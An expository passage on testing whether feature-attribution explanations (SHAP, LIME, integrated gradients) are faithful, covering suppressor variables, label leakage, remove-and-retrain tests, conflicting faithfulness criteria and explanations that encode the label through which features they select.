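A feature can also matter a great deal to a model while being unrelated to the label. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable if it improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, give a minimal example. Let the label Y be 1 or −1, let X₂ be noise that has nothing to do with Y, and let

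X₁ = Y − X₂

The best linear model adds the two features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the model correctly returns 1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are −2 for X₁ and 3 for X₂. X₂ gets the larger score even though it is pure noise, and knowing X₂ alone would not help anyone predict Y.

The cancellation does not have to be perfect. In their other example, X₁ is the label plus some noise, and X₂ is only noise, but the two noises have a correlation of c. If their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the best linear model gives the features weights in the ratio

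1 : −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.9, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the weight on X₂ is −1.8 times the weight on X₁. If both labels are equally common, X₁ alone predicts the label correctly 69% of the time, X₂ alone 50%, and the two together 87%. As s₁ increases relative to s₂, the size of the weight on X₂ grows without limit relative to the weight on X₁.

Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common in real data. Suppose a disease is linked to blood pressure but not to age, and healthy blood pressure rises with age. A good model will subtract the normal pressure for the patient's age, so age will get a substantial attribution. A doctor might conclude that aging protects against the disease.

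LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressors, and so do the weights of a simple linear model. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot reliably be used to validate models or to make scientific discoveries. They also question whether the model in the first example "uses" X₂, since its output is independent of X₂. But the scores −2 and 3 accurately describe how the model reached its sum, and they would tend to pass tests of faithfulness, which check an attribution against the model. The scores mislead only when someone reads them as information about Y. Correcting that reading requires knowing how the features and the label are related in the data, which cannot be learned from the model's weights.

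### Attributions read as findings

Many researchers read attributions this way. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used one of them to explain a model. Of these, 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. The conclusions were about whether a feature had a positive or negative effect on the outcome, whether one feature mattered more than another, or which features were most important. One paper used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer, and another told hotel managers to plan their services around the features with high scores.

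Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such conclusions are reliable by generating data from simple linear formulas, so that they knew the true effect of every feature. The attributions typically did not match the true effects and often had the wrong sign, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. This happened even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

The loan model shows how an attribution's sign can mislead. Each extra 10,000 of income adds two points to the score, but our applicant's attribution for income is −2 because they earn less than average. Someone who took the sign as the direction of the effect would conclude that income lowers the score. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. This recovers the loan model's weights, but it cannot show whether income helps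 people repay. The researchers recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Tracing the label

An evaluator can check for a label-defining feature by finding out how the label was made. The evaluator should:

1. Find the rule or the person that produced the label, and when.
2. Mark every input that entered the rule, that reveals someone's suspicion of the outcome, or that staff recorded after the outcome.
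3. Retrain the model without the marked inputs, keeping the data split and the settings the same.
4. Compare the accuracy and the attributions of the two models.

The first and most important step is to find out how the labels were assigned, and looking at the data is a poor substitute. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* describes a model that sorts patients into five groups using biomarkers, several of which are diagnostic markers for the diseases being predicted. The researchers considered whether a biomarker had defined the groups and argued against it, partly because no single biomarker separated the groups perfectly. But a rule can combine several measurements. SOFA's kidney score, for example, is the higher of two scores, one for creatinine and one for urine output, so the two measurements together determine it but neither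 always does so alone. The researchers had also used the biomarkers to infer which disease each group probably represented, which suggests that they did not know how the labels were assigned.

Retraining without a feature can lower accuracy even if the feature doesn't define the label, because removing any useful input or a suppressor can have this effect. Testing the feature alone helps distinguish these cases. Bilirubin reproduces the liver score by itself, whereas the suppressor X₂ predicts nothing. Accuracy may also fall only slightly when a label-defining feature is removed, because the remaining inputs may include a close substitute. If the lender deleted "missed payments" but kept "late fees charged", the model could recover most of the employee's rule.

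The check is slightly different for text, because the wording may contain the label. *Note2Narr* describes a system that turns school counsellors' brief notes into longer accounts of students' mental health. Its developers searched the accounts for the labels and for phrases such as "diagnosed with". The student's true condition and its severity appeared close together in 14 of 224 students' records, and diagnostic phrases appeared in 47. They then masked this wording and compared the results, keeping the model family, data split and settings the same.

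The best comparison uses a label from a different source. In *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019) asked doctors to record each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. According to Hagmann and Riezler, these judgements agreed only weakly with Sepsis-3 labels, with a kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model trained on the doctors' judgements linked higher platelet counts to a greater risk of sepsis. SOFA gives points for low counts, so a model that had only recovered the official rule would not show this link. The judgements are not fully independent of the official definition, since doctors know it and look at the same laboratory results, but they don't follow a fixed formula that a model can copy.

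### When a label-defining feature is legitimate

Doctors are right to diagnose liver failure from bilirubin, and a hospital may reasonably want software that does the same. The problem is using the same measurement to define and predict the label, then presenting the match as evidence. If the aim is only to apply the definition, programming the thresholds directly is easier than training a network and makes it clear that the result is true by definition.

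Such a feature can also be legitimate when the model uses it to predict a later label. Hagmann and colleagues suggest forecasting a patient's future measurements from today's and then applying the label's definition to the forecast. Today's bilirubin is a fair input for predicting tomorrow's, because tomorrow's value could be different. The forecast still has to be checked against a real measurement. Researchers sometimes fill gaps in a dataset by repeating the patient's last known value, and a model could then score well by repeating its input.

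The lender can legitimately use past missed payments as an input if the label is whether a borrower misses payments during the following year. Past and future missed payments may well be related, but the borrower's later payments can still contradict the model's prediction.

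## Testing an attribution against the model

Tracing a label shows where a model's criteria came from. An evaluator also needs to know whether an attribution identifies those criteria correctly. The evaluator can check it against the model, but the explanation method already used the model to compute it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance, so evaluators have no known correct answer to check against.

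Checking an attribution against the model is reasonable, because the model's outputs are the best evidence of what the model does, but the check becomes circular when it reuses the outputs that produced the attribution. Occlusion gave missed payments a score of −5 because the model returned −2 for our applicant and 3 for the same applicant with one missed payment. An evaluator who runs those two inputs again and finds a difference of five has only repeated the calculation. A useful test needs a fact that the explanation method did not use and that could have proved the attribution wrong.

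### Predicting an altered application

The simplest test is to change the application and see whether the explanation predicts what the model does. Suppose a letter restates the lender's criterion: each missed payment deducts five points, the applicant scored −2, and the pass mark is 6. An evaluator can derive two predictions from the letter and run the model to check them.

| Missed payments | Prediction from the letter | Prediction from "your score was too low" | Model's output |
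|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, refused | none | 3, refused |
| 0 | 8, approved | none | 8, approved |

The restated criterion passes. The restated outcome makes no prediction about an altered application, so no result could count against it.

If the lender wrote the letter from occlusion scores, only the second row is a real test, because the score of 3 in the first row was already used to calculate them. A different model could ignore the first missed payment and subtract five points for the second. It would return −2 for our applicant and 3 for the same application with one missed payment or none. Occlusion would still give missed payments −5, and a lender who read this as "five points for each missed payment" would still get the first row right. Only the application with no missed payments would reveal the mistake, since the letter's rule gives 8 and an approval, while the model returns 3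 and refuses.

Evaluators should write down their predictions before running the model. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, give the example of a doctor who sees an attribution map highlight fat in the liver and assumes that the model has learned to recognize fatty liver. They propose first stating a hypothesis, such as "when a picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the crossing gets at least 80% of the attribution", and then measuring how well the attributions fit it. This guards against confirmation bias, but it doesn't test whether the attributions are accurate. If SHAP scores are inaccurate, a hypothesis can fit them and still be false of the model.

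### Deleting and restoring features

Deletion tests extend the same idea to the whole ranking. The evaluator replaces the highest-scoring feature with a stand-in value, then the next highest as well, and so on, recording the output each time. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. A common measure, which Wojciech Samek and colleagues proposed in 2016, averages the change over the steps:

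(1 / (L + 1)) × Σ from k = 0 to L of ( s(x) − s(xₖ) )

Here s is the model's support for the decision, xₖ is the input with the top k features replaced, and L is the number of steps. For a refusal, s is the loan score with its sign reversed. Replacing our applicant's missed payments, then income, then years in the job with average values takes the loan score from −2 to 3, 5 and 7. The changes from the original score are 0, 5, 7 and 9, which average 5.25. A ranking that put missed payments last would give changes of 0, 2, 4 and 9, which average 3.75, so the correct ranking scores higher on the test.

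In insertion, the evaluator works in reverse, starting from an uninformative input, such as a blurred photograph or the average applicant, and restoring the highest-scoring features first. Restoring only our applicant's missed payments lowers the average applicant's score from 7 to 2, while restoring income or years in the job alone lowers it to 5. Any one of these changes would be enough for a refusal, so an evaluator who recorded only the decision could not tell a good ranking from a bad one.

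The first step of a deletion test repeats what occlusion did, but later steps remove several features together and can give unexpected results. A high score still needs careful interpretation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one can search directly for the deletion order that changes the output most. Such an order would score very well because it was designed for the test.

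A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike any the model has seen. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with the average colour. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the first classifier had failed largely because the altered pictures were unlike those it was trained on. An attribution could score well in a deletion test because removing the pixels it selected made the picture unfamiliar to the model.

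### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues call their solution ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The evaluator computes attributions for every picture in the training and test sets, blanks out the highest-scoring pixels, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better attribution method. This checks the attributions against an outside fact, which is how well a new model can still learn the labels from the remaining pixels.

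The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The features were deliberately ranked in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as useless features were removed, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

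On real photographs, integrated gradients, plain gradients and a third basic method did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine scores from 15 noisy copies of each picture did much better than random, but another method of this kind, SmoothGrad, did worse than a single estimate.

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs but changes what the evaluator measures. The attributions describe the original model, and the new one can learn from features that the original ignored. If the evaluator removed missed payments from the lender's records and retrained, the new model could use late fees as a substitute and lose little accuracy. ROAR would then give the correct attribution of −5 a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is gone, and recommend testing at several levels of removal. *On Pitfalls of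 RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another problem, a "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores. ROAR can also fail because of encoding, when an attribution's choice of pixels gives away the label.

### Why ROAR can misjudge a good attribution

Cai and colleagues trace many of ROAR's odd results to negative scores. An attribution for "this is a 7" gives positive scores to pixels that support 7 and negative scores to pixels that support some other digit. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negative ones stay in the image. In two of their examples, the pixels left over from a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those left over from a 9 form a 4.

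These leftovers can predict the label better than they did in the original pictures. Suppose 100 pictures contain a certain upright stroke, and 70 of them are 1s and 30 are 7s. ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s, where it gets a high score because it supports the correct answer, but leaves it in the 7s, where it counts against the correct answer. Before the deletion, 30% of the pictures with the stroke were 7s. Afterwards all of them are, and a new model can easily learn this. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for features that two or more classes share.

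A pixel can get a negative attribution score even if it supports the correct class. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a stroke raises the raw score for 7 by one point and the raw score for 1 by two, the probability of 7 falls. Negative attribution scores in the middle of an object therefore don't necessarily mean the attribution is bad.

Their main remedy is to reverse the order of removal. Keep-and-retrain, or KEAR, removes the lowest-scoring pixels and trains a new model on the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better attribution. KAFT takes less compute because it adjusts the original model instead of training a new one. KAFT-C adjusts only the last layer, which keeps the test closer to the model that the attribution describes and can be 100 times as fast as KEAR. |RAFT-C| also adjusts only the last layer, but it removes the pixels with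 the largest scores, whether positive or negative, so lower accuracy indicates a better attribution.

The extended version of the paper (2025) gives the accuracies for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after the removal of 90% of the pixels:

| Test | Better result | Random pixels | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | lower | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
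| KEAR | higher | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| KAFT-C | higher | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| \|RAFT-C\| | lower | 32.9% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% |

Integrated gradients ranks last under ROAR, below random choice, and first under the other three tests. Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain and called it "a poor discriminator between estimators". Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed methods that keep the sign of each score with methods that discard it, and ROAR treats the two differently.

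Cai and colleagues judge their tests partly by whether the results match expectations. They chose three methods among which theory suggested integrated gradients should rank first, and treated its consistent first place as evidence for the tests. Using those tests to show that integrated gradients is a good method would then be circular. The argument about negative scores supports the tests better because it does not depend on which method ranks first.

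A method expected to do well can also do poorly on these tests. On SwinT, a newer type of image classifier, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random choice, possibly because opposing effects cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features zero, although resetting either one alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1. The two zeros correctly sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is also 0.

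The extended version suggests reading ROAR and KEAR together. If an attribution method works, a model trained on the pixels the method ranks highest should outperform one trained on the pixels it ranks lowest. Integrated gradients meets this condition on all three of the smaller datasets. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad meet it on MNIST but narrowly fail on the other two.

### Scrambling the model

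In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that changes the model instead of the input. The evaluator randomizes the model's parameters, or the labels in its training data, and measures how much the attributions change. If an attribution describes what the model has learned, either randomization should change it.

Suppose an evaluator replaces the loan model's weights of 2, 1 and −5 with 1, 3 and −2. Our applicant's attributions should change from −2, −2 and −5 to −1, −6 and −2. If the method still returns the old list, its output doesn't depend on the weights. An edge detector, which Hooker and colleagues used as a control, would fail this test because it finds the outlines in a photograph without using any model. Its output could still look convincing, since the outlines usually belong to the object.

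Passing the test shows only that the attributions depend on the model. A faulty program that reversed every sign would return 2, 2 and 5 for the original loan model and 1, 6 and 2 for the scrambled one. Its output would change as much as a correct program's, even though it would show missed payments as helping applicants.

### Models whose attributions are known

Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by testing an explanation method on a model whose correct attributions they already know. The loan model is an example, since anyone can read its weights. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, did this with models of the form

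F(x) = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ

where each part uses one or more features and adds a known amount to the output. If one part uses features 1 and 2 together, there is no single correct way to divide its contribution, so they compare the sum of the two attributions with the known total.

They generated 2,000 such models and tested five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. SHAP was the most accurate, but every method became less accurate as the models used more features or combined them in more complicated ways. They also trained additive models on real data, including credit applications from the scoring company FICO. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. On one kind of model for the credit data, SHAP's error was 0.003 and LIME's was 0.949. On a neural network with the same additive structure, SHAP's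 error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.193.

LIME may have done poorly partly because its numbers measure something different from the known contributions. Suppose one part of a model is x² and x is 3, so that part contributes 9. A straight line that closely follows the curve at that point has a slope of 6. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply LIME's slopes by the feature values, which would give 18. The line's intercept of −9 would make up the difference, but their calculation doesn't assign the intercept to any feature. LIME could therefore describe the curve near 3 correctly and still be far from the known contribution.

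The attributions from these methods add up to an estimate of the model's output. Carmichael and Scheirer also found that methods with more accurate estimates did not reliably have more faithful attributions, so an evaluator who checked only the estimates could choose a less faithful method.

Testing an attribution method on models whose correct attributions are known provides the strongest evidence of the kinds discussed here, but only about how the method performs on those models. A method that fails on simple additive models is unlikely to do well on a large neural network, where features interact far more, and it may fail on the large network even if it passes on the simple models.

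### When the criteria disagree

Even a perfectly run test may not settle whether an attribution is faithful, because different tests can prefer different lists. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examine three common criteria:

- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. Lower is better.
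- Sufficiency is how far the output falls when the evaluator keeps only the top features. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the evaluator removes the top features. Higher is better.

The test uses a model with four features, each on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The test then scores three lists of attributions, taking the two highest-ranked features in each list as its top features.

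| Attributions | Top features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each list scores best on one criterion. The first gives the exact effect of each single change, but it scores worst on the other two criteria. The model's features interact, so the effect of one depends on the others. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three are on, but when only features 1 and 2 are on, the output is only 1. In the loan model, the effects add up, and the true attributions score best on all three criteria.

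Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria give conflicting results because a list of attributions does not specify what its numbers mean. "Missed payments: −5" could mean that the score would change by five if the applicant had an average record, that missed payments were the most important feature, or that they alone were enough for a refusal. Before choosing a test, an evaluator has to decide which of these claims the reader will rely on.

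The choice can affect what a refused applicant learns. Shanklin and colleagues study a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who used a version of Shapley's rule to select the reasons in a refusal notice. In one hypothetical case, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise the score by 3 and recent credit applications by 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

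Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two features is bad, and both are bad, improving only one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases. They want evaluators to state and defend their choice, which would also make it harder for a lender to run several tests and report only the one it passed.

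### Explanatory inversion

One proposed test looks for explanatory inversion, which occurs when an attribution is driven by the model's output instead of by how the inputs produced it. This comes closer to the everyday complaint that post-hoc explanations are mere rationalizations. For example, a program could look only at our applicant's score of −2 and return attributions of −2, −2 and −5, as it would for everyone with that score. Those attributions are correct for our applicant. A second applicant with the same income, twelve years in the job and four missed payments also scores 6 + 12 − 20 = −2, but the correct attributions are −2, +8 and −15. The program's attributions still add up to the required −9, so checking the total would not catch the mistake.

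Inversion Quantification, a 2025 framework, scores an explanation's inversion by how much it relies on the output and how far it departs from the true relationship between inputs and output. Its developers injected a spurious feature into synthetic data, meaning one that accompanies the outcome but isn't a reason for it. LIME and SHAP both showed inversion on tables, images and text, particularly when spurious correlations were present.

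The developers also proposed a remedy, Reproduce-by-Poking, which changes the inputs and checks whether the output responds as the attributions imply. On the synthetic data, it reduced inversion by an average of 1.8% across several explanation methods and types of data. If that is a relative reduction, it would lower a score from 0.500 to 0.491. A change this small is weak evidence that the remedy makes explanations noticeably better.

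The reliance component is also hard to interpret, because accurate attributions have to change with the output. If our applicant missed a third payment, the score would fall from −2 to −7 and the correct attribution for missed payments would go from −5 to −10. The total of SHAP's scores has to change by exactly as much as the output. A measure that treated this change as a sign of inversion would rate a correct list worse than one that never changed. The paper's description and formula also seem inconsistent about whether a high or low reliance value indicates inversion, so the value is difficult to interpret on its own.

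A similar mistake affects tests of robustness, which usually expect attributions to stay the same when the input changes slightly. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that these tests largely ignore whether the output changed. When they added a small amount of random noise to a picture, the classifier got about half of the altered copies wrong, and slightly more noise raised this to 85%. An attribution that stayed the same for the misclassified copies would miss a real change in the model's behaviour. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing attributions only between similar inputs that receive nearly the same output.

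Comparing inputs that have the same output but differ in ways that matter to the model would also be a more direct way to look for inversion. The two applicants who both score −2 are such a pair. If a method gives them the same list, it must be ignoring how each applicant reached that score.

### A faithful account of a mistaken rule

Inversion is a failure of faithfulness, but an explanation can be circular without it. Suppose the lender meant to subtract half a point for each missed payment, but an employee typed −5 instead of −0.5. With the intended weight, our applicant would have scored 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, and the lender would have approved the application.

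The attributions of −2, −2 and −5 would still pass tests of faithfulness, because they describe the model the lender ran. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant this, but it would support only the claim that the model refused for the stated reasons, not line 4 of the lender's argument, that the lender ought to refuse anyone the model refuses.

ROAR and KEAR use information from outside the model, because they train new models on the labels. If the labels record repayment, a drop in accuracy after removing missed payments would suggest that missed payments help to predict default. But the new models would learn their own weights, so the result would not show that five points is the right deduction or that 6 is the right pass mark. A trial like the month when the lender approved everyone could reveal the typing error, because it would show how often people with our applicant's record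 repay.

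## Attributions that reveal the prediction by which features they select

Hypothetical software explains whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a common cold by showing the doctor one fact from the patient's record. The software first reads the whole record. If pneumonia is likely, it shows the patient's height, and otherwise it shows their hair colour. Neither fact has any bearing on pneumonia, but a doctor who noticed the pattern could diagnose patients from which fact it showed, as accurately as the software could from the full record.

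Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, use this example to show a weakness in the many tests that score an explanation by how well the features it shows predict the label. The height-or-hair explanation would score very well, but only because the software used its prediction to choose the feature. Anyone who took the score as evidence that height matters to pneumonia would be reasoning in a circle.

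### The definition of encoding

An explanation that shows only some features gives information through the values of those features and through the choice of them. Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if the choice helps to predict the label even for someone who already knows the values. Let v be a set of features, let a be their values, and let E be 1 when the method selects exactly that set and 0 when it does not. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that the method makes with more than zero probability,

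P(y | xᵥ = a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | xᵥ = a)

Their main worked example uses three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label equals a with probability 0.9 when c is 1, and equals b with the same probability when c is 0. The explanation shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0.

Suppose a reader sees "a = 1". Half the time the label depends on a, and half the time it depends on b, which a says nothing about. From the value alone, the chance that the label is 1 is therefore

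½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

A reader who knows how the method chooses features can also infer that c is 1, which raises the chance to 0.9. The value of a provides about 0.12 bits of information, and the choice of a provides another 0.41. More than three-quarters of the information comes from c, which the explanation never shows.

Encoding requires that the values shown leave some doubt about which features the method would select, and that the selection provide information about the label beyond what those values provide. A method that always shows the same features therefore cannot encode, and neither can one that selects features using a random number unrelated to the label. If an explanation does not encode, readers can interpret the values it shows without accounting for how the features were selected.

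### Three types

The height-or-hair explanation is position-based encoding, in which the location of the selected feature reveals the label. Such encoding also occurs in practice. Puli and colleagues cite methods that explained a handwritten digit by selecting one black background pixel whose position predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy.

In prediction-based encoding, the attribution method uses the whole input to determine the answer, then selects the feature that best suggests that answer by itself. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," the words "not great" show that the reviewer disliked the film, but "terrible" is usually a stronger sign of a bad review. A method that selects only "terrible" points to the correct answer with a word about the reviewer's day.

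An explanation with marginal encoding leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter, as c does in the coin example. Puli and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. If the explanation shows only the scan or only the X-ray, the doctor cannot see why that image was relevant.

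A lender could do the same thing if it judged homeowners by missed payments and tenants by years in the job, and its letters named only the feature it had used. A homeowner and a tenant with identical records could then receive different reasons, and neither letter would mention that the reasons differed because of home ownership.

### How models learn to encode

Some explanation methods train two models together, a selector that picks the features to show and a predictor that infers the label from them. Training adjusts both to make the predictions accurate. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that the selector can therefore learn to predict the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of features, without anyone programming it to do so.

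*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can start by accident. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews, but the selector happens to pick them more often in positive ones. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. Picking full stops in positive reviews then improves the predictor's accuracy, so training makes the selector do it more often. In one hand-picked example, the selector explained a positive opinion of a beer's appearance by showing a single full stop.

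Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on random fragments that made up 10% of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, whereas a predictor trained on whole reviews got only about 58% right when given the same fragments. The fragments therefore contained little about the beer. The predictor trained on fragments did not do well on new reviews, so it may have memorized fragments instead of learning a code.

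There is stronger evidence that models can encode when someone trains them to. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied neural networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. These networks select part of each graph as an explanation before they classify it, so their explanations are not post-hoc, but they can encode in the same way. In an artificial dataset, the label depended on whether a graph had more red points or more blue ones. Every graph also contained one green point and one violet point. The researchers trained three kinds of network to show the green point for one label and the violet point for the other. All three were at least 99% accurate, although their explanations almost never showed the red and blue points that determined the label.

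Standard faithfulness checks often missed the problem. When Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to explain the sentiment of film reviews with a comma or a full stop, existing checks rejected between 4% and 51% of the explanations, depending on the check and the network. Their new check, which combines several ways of altering the rest of the graph, rejected between 49% and 62%. On handwritten digits explained by background pixels, the new check rejected every explanation, but two existing checks rejected 99%. The researchers also found such explanations in networks that nobody had manipulated.

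### Label leakage

An explanation can also reveal the answer because the explanation method received it as an input. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its attributions depend on which class it has to explain. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are all class-dependent. For the same patient, such a method gives high scores to the features that support pneumonia when it explains that diagnosis, and to other features when it explains a cold. If an evaluator always requests an explanation of the patient's true diagnosis, that diagnosis influences which features score highest, which is called label leakage.

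Jethani and colleagues prove three results, or lemmas, about it:

- If a class-dependent method receives the true label, its top features can predict the label better, on average, than all the features together.
- A method that does not receive a class can never do this.
- If a class-dependent method receives the model's predicted class instead, it cannot leak the true label on average, because the prediction comes from the features. But for some inputs its top features can make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

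They illustrate the problem with a hospital discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the chance of readmission might be 55%. A method that has to explain readmission may leave out "denies", because that word counts against readmission. Based on the remaining words, the chance could appear to be 80%.

The leak can make an explanation look better at predicting the outcome than the full record. Suppose the notes of 100 patients each imply a 50% chance of readmission, and 50 of the patients are readmitted. For those 50, the method shows only the words that suggest readmission, which alone imply an 80% chance. For the other 50, it shows only the words that suggest no readmission, which imply a 20% chance. The selected words therefore give the true outcome a probability of 80% for every patient, compared with 50% for the full notes, but only because the method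 used the outcomes to select the words.

Using the predicted class avoids this but can still produce a one-sided explanation. Suppose someone applies to our lender with an income of 80,000, one year in the job and three missed payments. The score is 16 + 1 − 15 = 2, so the lender refuses. Compared with the average applicant, the attributions are +8 for income, −3 for years in the job and −10 for missed payments. A refusal letter would normally list only the last two. A reader who knew that the average score was 7 and saw only −3 and −10 would calculate this applicant's score as −6, which makes a fairly close decision look clear-cut.

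### Distribution-aware methods

Jethani and colleagues propose choosing features that keep the probability of every class close to what it is given the full input. They call such methods distribution-aware. One way to measure the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(y | all features) × log₂ ( P(y | all features) / P(y | features shown) )

The sum covers every possible label. In the hospital example, showing "chest pain" moves the probability of readmission from 55% to 80%, so

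D = 0.55 × log₂(0.55 / 0.80) + 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.20) ≈ 0.23 bits

If showing "denies chest pain" leaves the probability at 55%, D is 0, and a distribution-aware method ranks the longer phrase higher. SHAP-KL, one of the methods that Jethani and colleagues introduce, uses Shapley's rule with −D as the payoff, so a feature gets credit for bringing the probabilities closer to their values given the full input.

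They compared seven class-dependent methods with three distribution-aware ones on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When the class-dependent methods were given the true label, the top features from many of them predicted it better than the full input did on all three datasets. SHAP-KL and a faster version, FastSHAP-KL, never receive the label, so they cannot leak it on average. Their top features generally did not predict the label better than the full input, and where they did, the gain was small and must have come from errors in the evaluating model. The class-dependent methods' gains were larger, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

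The advantage was less clear when the class-dependent methods received the predicted class, as they usually would in practice. The score below is the average log-probability that a separate model assigns to the true label as an evaluator reveals more of the top features. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Type | Heart recordings | Retina photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
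| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| Integrated gradients | class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

*Have We Learned to Explain?* introduces REAL-X, which trains a selector with a predictor that has learned from random sets of features. REAL-X scored best on the heart recordings and worst on the retina photographs, and the researchers could not get it to train properly on the notes. LIME and SHAP did slightly better than SHAP-KL on the notes, but the margins of error overlap. A distribution-aware method therefore protects against leaking the true label but doesn't always select the most predictive features.

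Jethani and colleagues also see a use for class-dependent methods when every explanation concerns the same class. A chemist who wants to know what makes molecules stop bacteria from growing can request an explanation of that class for every molecule. Refusal letters are similar because they all explain refusals. The reader already knows the decision, so the selected features don't leak it, although the letter may still omit everything in the applicant's favour.

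### A stricter condition

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define leakage so that it covers hidden features as well as the label. A selection has label leakage if knowing how the method chose it changes the probability of the label. It has feature leakage if the same knowledge changes the probability of any feature that the method left out. They prove that a method avoids both if and only if

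P(selection | selected values) = P(selection | all values, label)

In other words, changing a hidden feature must never change how likely the selection is. Their smallest example has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label that is their sum:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

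Each entry in the last column occurs in only one row, so a reader who knows the method can recover both features and the label from one value or none, even though working out the sum normally requires both features.

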